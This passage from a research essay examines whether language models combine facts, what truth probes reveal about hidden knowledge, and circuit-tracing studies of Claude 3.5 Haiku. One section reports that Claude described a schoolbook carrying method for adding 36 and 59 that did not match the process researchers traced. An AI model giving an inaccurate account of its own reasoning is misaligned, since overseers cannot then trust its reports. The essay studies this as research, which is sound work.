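The two explanations place the fault in different lookups, but both may be right because they come from different cases. Shi changed the first fact and left the second alone, and well-known second facts probably appeared in many combinations in the model's original training data. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained failed when it had never combined the second fact with anything. This difference might also explain why Llama 3 could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented ones, which Balesni and colleagues found surprising. It would also fit the results for the invented biographies, where the models failed on exactly the people who never appeared in combined text.

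Most of this evidence about mechanisms comes from small models. The biography models had fewer than a billion weights, and Shi's largest had 14 billion. Balesni and colleagues mention that Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced both two-step circuits and shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so at least one commercial model seems to use both.

### Attempts to close the gap

Writing out the steps helps because it turns the linking item from an output into an input. Once a model has written "*Hamlet* takes place in Denmark", it can process the word "Denmark" as input and start the second lookup from the first layer. This avoids the problems of both timing and form.

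Letting a model reason at greater length can reduce these failures. Yu and colleagues had already let their models write one to four sentences of reasoning, and many still failed. When Qwen3 could use up to about 16,000 tokens, it corrected 13 of 18 failures on questions with four facts, 7 of 10 with six and 3 of 4 with eight. Its failure rate on questions that passed the checks fell to between 19 and 29 per cent. It made almost no mistakes in ranking events by date, but it still failed 53 per cent of the questions about which events came before or after a given one.

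Meng and colleagues looked at questions that a model had failed despite getting both steps right. Asking the model to think step by step only partly helped. Spelling out the sub-questions in the prompt helped much more, raising the average score on these questions from about 7 to 40 out of 100. However, a user who can write the sub-questions has already done part of the reasoning.

Training can also narrow the gap, though the gains are small on questions that need more facts than the training questions did. Yu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 for correct answers to questions that required combining two or four facts. The model's failure rate fell from 70 to 25 per cent on four-fact questions, but only from 81 to 74 per cent on eight-fact questions. Longer training that included questions with six and eight facts lowered the eight-fact failure rate to 36 per cent. Training the same model to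 imitate written reasoning on the shorter questions raised its failure rate on four-fact questions to 77 per cent.

Other researchers have tried to repair the lookups directly:

- Shi added a term to the training process that makes the phrase for the linking item resemble the way the model reads the item itself. One model then answered 71 per cent of the questions that used a new fact as a first step, compared with 30 per cent after ordinary training and 54 per cent from its own knowledge.
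- Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the network twice. The second pass could then use the lookup that the first pass had learned, and the network succeeded on all the kinds of combination they tested.
- Venuto and Venuto kept an ordinary network but also showed it each single fact in the position that a second fact occupies in a two-hop question. This closed the gap completely in a world of 200 invented items. It worked fully only if the network saw all the facts in this format and also practised some combinations.

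These results suggest that ordinary networks can learn to combine facts, but it is unclear whether the last two methods would work on a large model trained on ordinary text. It is also unclear how large the gap is in the flagship models of 2026, and how much of it remains when those models write out their steps. Karmim and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the gap in Claude, Gemini and Mistral models, but Khandelwal and Pavlick's figures are for models from 2025 or before, and the 2026 experiments used much smaller ones.

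### Is a known fact a part of the model?

When we say that a model knows the capital of Denmark, we usually mean that it answers correctly when asked. That is an ability of the whole network, because every question runs through all the layers. Two correct answers therefore test the same network on different inputs rather than testing two components, so we shouldn't treat the two facts as sound parts that form an unsound whole.

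Someone who can juggle and ride a unicycle may not be able to juggle on a unicycle, so having two abilities does not guarantee being able to combine them. We cannot infer from the compositionality gap alone whether a model's layers work properly, just as we cannot infer from the failure to juggle on a unicycle whether the person's arms and legs do.

In assume-guarantee terms, the single questions show that the network turns the word "Denmark" into "Copenhagen". The two-hop question needs a different guarantee, that the later layers can turn an internal representation of Denmark into "Copenhagen". Tests of single facts don't check that guarantee, so finding out whether a model can combine facts requires testing combinations.

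Yavuz's experiments also count against the idea that a network stores a fact in one place. For each of 32 chains that a model had answered correctly, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model answers the first question alone. In a chain from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar, the answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Across the three models, the answer began with the linking item in 26 of the 32 chains, while the same change to 12 random neurons never altered an answer in this way.

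In 17 of the 28 chains where patching made the linking item more probable than the answer, either of two groups with no neurons in common could produce this effect, so the 12 neurons are not necessarily the part that holds the second step. Activations from an unrelated chain also disrupted the answers, so the patching may have worked partly by damaging the right answer and not just by supplying the wrong one.

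Layers are better candidates for components, and Zhang and colleagues' network comes closest to the frost warning. Its lower layers found the right linking item, and its upper layers did what training on single facts had fitted them to do, but the upper layers could not use the lower layers' output. Nobody has specified what a layer should do, though, so we could equally say that the upper layers failed at the second lookup. In the models that Shi retrained, an earlier stage often failed to supply the new item at all. So even when researchers look inside, they do not find plainly sound circuits producing a false conclusion.

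A wrong answer to a two-hop question need not express a false belief. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* takes place, and it answers "Denmark" at once but "Copenhagen" after writing out the steps. It probably does not believe that the capital of Denmark is Denmark. A representationalist could say that it has two true beliefs and has not yet combined them, much as David Lewis had not combined his beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway. On the behaviour-based view, the model is disposed to answer correctly in some circumstances and not in others, and there may be no simple answer to whether it believes that the capital of the country where *Hamlet* takes place is Copenhagen.

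## What accurate inner signals show about what a model believes

When a language model gives a wrong answer, its activations may still contain information about the right one. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read it from the activations. If the probe is accurate, people often conclude that the model knew the answer. Whether they are right depends on what the probe has detected and what the rest of the network does with it.

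### How a probe works

Researchers usually build a probe for truth in four steps:

1. They run the model on many statements that they have already labelled true or false.
2. They record the activations of one layer at the end of each statement.
3. They fit a weight for each number in that list, so that the weighted total tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They test the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting.

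Suppose a layer has only two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe has learned the weights 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. The total is (2 × 1.5) + (1 × −1) − 1 = 1, which a standard formula converts into a 73 per cent probability that the statement is true. Researchers often report a ranking score (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher total than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

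A probe for frost would need only the number on the wire. Trained on readings labelled "frost" and "no frost", it would learn that a number below 0 means frost, and it would be right even in the living room. The wire carries the information, but nothing in the original system uses it correctly. The system identifies frost correctly only with the probe, which researchers have added.

An accurate probe shows that a simple rule can separate true from false statements of the kind tested. It does not show that later layers use the information, or even that the probe has detected truth. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and a single change made the other half invalid. A probe on the smallest model had a ranking score of 0.96. When the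 researchers removed the premises, which made it impossible to work out whether the conclusion followed, a probe still scored 0.82. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself.

The premises mattered more when the invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". For these, a probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the activations contained some information about validity. But when Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted which were correct about as well as the probes or better, so researchers could have mistaken a signal in the text for hidden knowledge.

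### Right answers that a model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence for hidden knowledge. For each question, the researchers list right answers and plausible wrong ones, use the model to score each answer, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. They define how well the model knows a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

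With this definition, we can directly compare outward scores, which use only the probabilities the model gives to words it might produce, with inner scores, which can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some inner score ranks the answers better than every outward score does.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidate answers were two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table shows how the model Gemma 2 did under each scoring method.

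| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer true when asked to check it | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the right answer if the model had not produced it. The probe did better than the best outward score for every model and every type of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

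On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 per cent when the researchers counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent. The probe can't simply have learned which answers the model is likely to produce, because it would then have ranked these answers low.

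Gekhman and colleagues compare this with having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison is apt in that the researchers had to supply the answer before the probe could pick it out. It is less apt because a person recognises the word herself when somebody else says it, whereas here the probe picked out the answer. Asking the model to check an answer is closer to the human case. This gave the best of the outward scores, but the probe still did better.

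The definition also requires an inner score to beat every possible outward score, which nobody can fully test. The study compared the probe with three outward scores, and a better one might reduce the gap.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Villuri and colleagues found an outward score that accounted for most of the gap on their own task. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES to all 1,200 questions about conclusions and premises. Half the conclusions were invalid, so it was right exactly half the time, even though the probe separated valid from invalid conclusions well.

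Before it answers, the model computes one score for YES and another for NO. Its margin is the YES score minus the NO score, and if it has to choose one of the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, with a ranking score of 0.89 for the margin alone. But every margin was above zero, so the model would answer YES to all of them when forced to choose. The output scores contained most of the information about validity, and the cut-off was in the wrong place, as in the frost warning.

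The researchers then moved the cut-off to about 2.9. They chose its exact value using 29 of the 30 argument structures in the test, checked it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Showing the model four worked examples had much the same effect, because the examples shifted the margins to centre on zero.

Larger models needed less correction. A model with 8 billion weights was right 94 per cent of the time without any adjustment when it had to choose between YES and NO. When it could write freely, it was right only 85 per cent of the time, largely because 113 of its answers contained neither word, a format problem unrelated to the cut-off.

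On the logic task, the probe kept a small advantage over the margin, 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest, so correcting the threshold explains most but not all of the gap. The probe's advantage was larger, 0.70 against 0.59, when the smallest model had to judge where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. With four to six moves, neither score was much better than guessing, so there was little hidden knowledge to find. These were all artificial tasks for fairly small models.

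A badly placed threshold can explain why a model answers wrongly when a probe is right, but not why the probe in *Inside-Out* ranks answers better than the model's own output scores do. Moving a threshold is equivalent to adding the same amount to every answer's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and Gekhman and colleagues compared only rankings.

### Common misconceptions and ordinary questions

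How much a probe adds to what a model's output shows also depends on the questions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied 11 models with up to 14 billion weights. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, probes on four of the models had ranking scores of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for scores based on the models' output. On three more ordinary sets of questions, one model's own probability that an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95. An inner score based on the average activations for right and wrong answers scored about the same, 0.91 to 0.97.

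This does not quite fit with *Inside-Out*, where the probe had an advantage on plain factual questions. Those questions were about obscure facts, and the probe had to rank many answers to each one, most of them mistakes the model itself had produced. Perhaps outward scores do well when the model can easily reject the wrong answers. This is only a guess, because nobody has run both tests on the same models and questions.

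Cho and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one set of questions may be useless on another. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average scores of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary sets. On a fifth set, they did worse than chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe trained on that set scored 0.99. The activations contained information about correctness for every set, but in different directions. Training on several sets at once raised scores on new sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models, but hardly helped the three oldest and smallest.

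To test whether the models used this information, the researchers added the probe's direction to a model's activations as it wrote answers. The error rate fell from 56 to 52 per cent, and subtracting the direction raised it to 61 per cent. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one point, so the probe's direction does affect the answers, but only slightly. In another test, they erased the direction, and a probe could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This shows that the direction is necessary for the probe, but not that the model needs it, although the researchers describe it as necessary.

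### A familiar name and an invented fact

Probes look for information that researchers have chosen in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) instead tried to discover which information Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, uses to produce its answers. They built a replacement model that imitates Claude's neurons with 30 million features, patterns of activation that researchers match to concepts. They used it to diagram how features affect one another on a particular prompt, then tested the diagram by changing the features in Claude itself.

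One set of prompts asked about people. If someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name that Claude does not recognise, Claude declines to answer. The diagram suggested the following mechanism:

1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks Claude something.
2. Features for unfamiliar names make them more active.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features instead.
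4. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "basketball".

When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Michael Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with a word suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But switching on the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to stop Claude from answering about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects, which suggested to them that they had found only part of the mechanism.

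The mechanism can also go wrong without intervention. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when asked about a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

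Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such mistakes can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This case is slightly different, because Claude knew something about Karpathy, but not the title of one of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues think it made a plausible guess because it knew that he works on deep learning.

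Whether any part erred depends on what the features mean, as with the frog that snaps at a pellet. The features were right about Karpathy if they mean "this name is familiar", but wrong if they mean "I can answer this question". The researchers' label, "known answer", does not settle what they mean.

Suppose that Claude recognises 100 researchers and can name a paper by 90 of them. A familiarity signal would be right about all 100, but using it to decide whether to answer would lead to the right decision for only 90. For the other ten, later features would still suppress the default of declining to answer, because they respond to familiarity as if it showed knowledge. If training favoured this reasonable shortcut because it usually works, every part could be working as it should when Claude invents a fact. But nobody has specified what the features should do, just as nobody has specified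 what a network's layers should do, so one could equally say that the features failed.

Testing many questions about each of many familiar people could help researchers determine whether "familiar" or "known answer" is the better label for the features. "Familiar" is better if the features respond to a famous name whatever the question, and "known answer" is better if they respond only when Claude can answer that particular question. Their weak response to Karpathy fits either label, since his name may be less familiar than Michael Jordan's.

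### A right answer and a wrong account of it

In a second case, Claude's output was correct but its description of how it got there was not. When Claude added 36 and 59, the replacement model's diagram showed two parallel routes. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, using features that act like an addition-table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

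The researchers then asked Claude how it had done the sum. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct and a good justification for the answer, but it does not match the process in the diagram. The diagram had the same routes when the researchers asked for the sum in this conversation.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned to do sums because training rewarded right answers, whatever process produced them. Nothing in that training would have made the explanation match the process. On this account, the part of the network that produced the explanation had no access to the method, so Claude was not concealing it. The split-brain patient who explained his choice of a shovel was in a similar position, although his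 surgeons had cut a connection that Claude may never have had.

Claude also uses the same addition features outside arithmetic problems, such as when it predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so adding 36 to it gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the table for last digits, but weaker evidence that it never carries a 1, since the diagram could have missed another process.

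The researchers estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They acknowledge that the replacement model reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly, so they could have missed some of what Claude does. The replacement model also takes as given which earlier words each layer draws on, so it cannot explain how Claude selects them.

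*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, introduced this kind of replacement model. A later study, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested it on a small logical network whose workings were already known. The replacement model could produce the right output while wrongly representing one process with many steps as a sum of several short ones. The study also found preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

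This fault matters for the addition study because it could make the tool present one long procedure as several short ones side by side, though that doesn't show it did so for 36 plus 59. The journal experiment is more secure because the researchers changed features in Claude and observed what Claude itself then predicted.

### Is there one correct way to divide a network?

These disagreements between tools raise the question of whether a network has one true set of parts. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells, but warn against taking the comparison too literally because features, unlike cells, are not yet clearly defined.

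A simple example shows why the answer may be no. Suppose a heating system stores two numbers, 20 for the temperature downstairs and 16 for the temperature upstairs. We could describe the same state as an average of 18 and a difference of 4. We can calculate either pair from the other, so we can describe anything the system does with these numbers in terms of either pair. An engineer will therefore find the downstairs temperature or the average, whichever she looks for.

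Researchers have the same freedom on a much larger scale with a layer's activations, which they can measure along any set of directions. Cho and colleagues located a small group of dimensions that carry information about correctness, but declined to interpret each one. Their method identifies the group as a whole and would work just as well if they rotated the directions within it.

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched small networks trained on simple logical functions and found many different circuits that could account for the same behaviour. Yavuz's two separate groups of neurons, either of which could change the answer to a two-hop question, are another example. That year Iwan Williams and colleagues also argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should not assume a network has a single correct decomposition. Philosophers of biology have long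 made a similar point about organisms. A physiologist who studies circulation and an embryologist who studies growth may divide the same body differently without either being wrong.

Someone who believes in one true decomposition could reply that training does not treat all directions alike. If a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, and only a few are relevant to any one text, then some directions will correspond to concepts that the network separates and others will be arbitrary mixtures. That may be true, and researchers could support it by showing that different tools, trained separately, recover the same features. But the tools sometimes recover different features, which weakens the case.

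Even when several decompositions are acceptable, some explain a given behaviour better than others. If the heating comes on whenever the average of the upstairs and downstairs temperatures falls below 18 degrees, the average explains this more simply than the two separate temperatures do. It also correctly predicts that warming the upstairs by one degree while cooling the downstairs by one degree will not affect the heating. If a fan comes on when the upstairs is too hot, the separate temperatures explain the fan better. Anyone who claims that part of a network is accurate or faulty should therefore specify how they are dividing the network into parts and which behaviour that division is meant to explain.

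### Whose belief is it?

Three different results could each be taken as what Gemma believed about the Volvo B58 question. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Gemma's most likely answer was "BMW", with a probability of 76 per cent. When asked to check answers one at a time, Gemma gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98 per cent probability of being true.

A probe can be more accurate than a model's output without being a better guide to what the model believes, because people and perhaps models have false beliefs. A probe that was always right about the world could not reveal a false belief. Cho and colleagues make a similar observation about common misconceptions. They say that when a model confidently asserts a wrong answer, its output reflects what it believes and not whether that belief is correct. On that view, their probes are more accurate than the output because the probes track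 something other than belief.

Gekhman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training their probe mostly on questions that the models had answered correctly. For those questions, the model's belief probably matches the truth. But the probe could still have learned to detect truth rather than belief where the two differ.

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024 for treating an inner state of a language model as something like a belief:

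1. Accuracy: the state is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
2. Coherence: the model's states fit together logically. If one represents a statement as probably true, another should represent its negation as probably false.
3. Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
4. Use: the model relies on the state in producing its output.

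A state can meet each condition more or less fully. Accuracy is the easiest to establish, and the probes in all three studies were accurate on the kinds of questions they were trained on.

Coherence has received less attention. Cho and colleagues did not test negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on negated ones, which is evidence against the claim that the probes had detected what the models believed. A model's output can also be incoherent. When Villuri and colleagues negated their question, so that every right answer changed, the smallest model still usually answered YES. If its answers were beliefs, it would believe that many conclusions both followed and did not follow.

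A probe trained on one set of questions usually failed on others, but one trained on several sets worked fairly well on new sets. The larger models may therefore represent correctness in some common way across different questions, but training a probe on a narrow range of questions is not enough to find it.

The hardest condition for hidden knowledge to meet is that the model uses it. Steering showed that the direction Cho and colleagues found has a modest effect on answers. But in the 9 per cent of cases that make *Inside-Out* so striking, the right answer apparently had almost no influence on what the model said. The better hidden a piece of knowledge is, the less reason we have to count it as the model's belief. The model might use the information for another purpose, such as checking answers, but researchers would have to show this separately.

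Research on the representations a model can put into words may help with this condition. Wes Gurnee and colleagues published a study of them in July 2026, and Anthropic describes a "workspace" in Claude that holds internal thoughts missing from its output. If a model can report the content of a state when asked, and also acts on it in other ways, that state is a better candidate for belief than one that only a probe can read. The addition case calls for caution, though, because Claude's fluent report of its method did not describe the process researchers found. A model's report is good evidence of a state only if changing the state would change the report.

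The main theories of belief agree about the hidden cases more than one might expect. Neither the behaviour-based view nor representationalism lets us infer a belief from an accurate probe alone. On the behaviour-based view, what Gemma believes depends on how it answers across many wordings and tasks, and its answers about the B58 are too mixed for a simple verdict. Representationalists can examine a model's inner states, but they still require a belief state to help cause behaviour. The pattern of behaviour across contexts seems to be the best guide to what a model believes, and probes and interventions are most useful for explaining that pattern.

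### From a feature to a belief

Researchers have to make three inferences to get from an inner signal to a claim about what a model believes, and each inference needs its own evidence. Going straight from the signal to the belief is level-mixing.

Researchers start inferring a circuit from a feature by labeling the feature. For example, they see that a feature is active when a prompt contains a famous name, and propose that it suppresses the features for declining to answer. They should first check that it responds to famous names in general, not just to the examples that suggested the label. They should then change it in the original model and see whether the other features change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels before measuring these effects. They point out that their method holds some activations in place, so a few of these tests were bound to succeed. They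 therefore give most weight to effects on the words Claude produces.

We can infer a model's behaviour from a circuit only if the circuit is faithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if researchers can disable all the connections outside it without changing the model's performance on the task. Resembling a circuit that earlier researchers found is not enough. The paper compares two methods whose circuits both overlapped heavily with earlier ones, and finds that one method's circuits were less faithful. This is possible because a circuit can contain 99 of the 100 parts it needs and still fail because the last one is missing.

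Even a faithful circuit can be misleading. A commenter on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers who disable many parts of a network at once can get almost any result from the few that remain. Suppose one part adds 5 to a total and another subtracts 5. Disabling both leaves the answer unchanged, so both look irrelevant, but disabling either alone makes it wrong. The commenter recommends disabling parts at random instead of all together, which would expose such pairs.

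The evidence on the familiar-name circuit supports a modest version of this second inference. Changing the features changed whether Claude answered, so they contribute to that decision. But the changes had to be large, and the "unfamiliar name" features did not stop Claude from answering about Jordan, so we cannot treat the circuit as the whole explanation.

A single answer is not enough to show what a model believes. Claude said that Karpathy wrote a paper on image recognition, and a circuit helps to explain why it answered instead of declining. Neither fact shows that Claude believed what it said. Researchers could ask Claude who wrote that paper. If it named Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who did write it, the earlier answer was probably a guess. If it still named Karpathy when asked in different words and languages, rejected the statement that he had no part in the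 paper, and relied on the claim when summarising his career, we would have good reason to say that it held a false belief.
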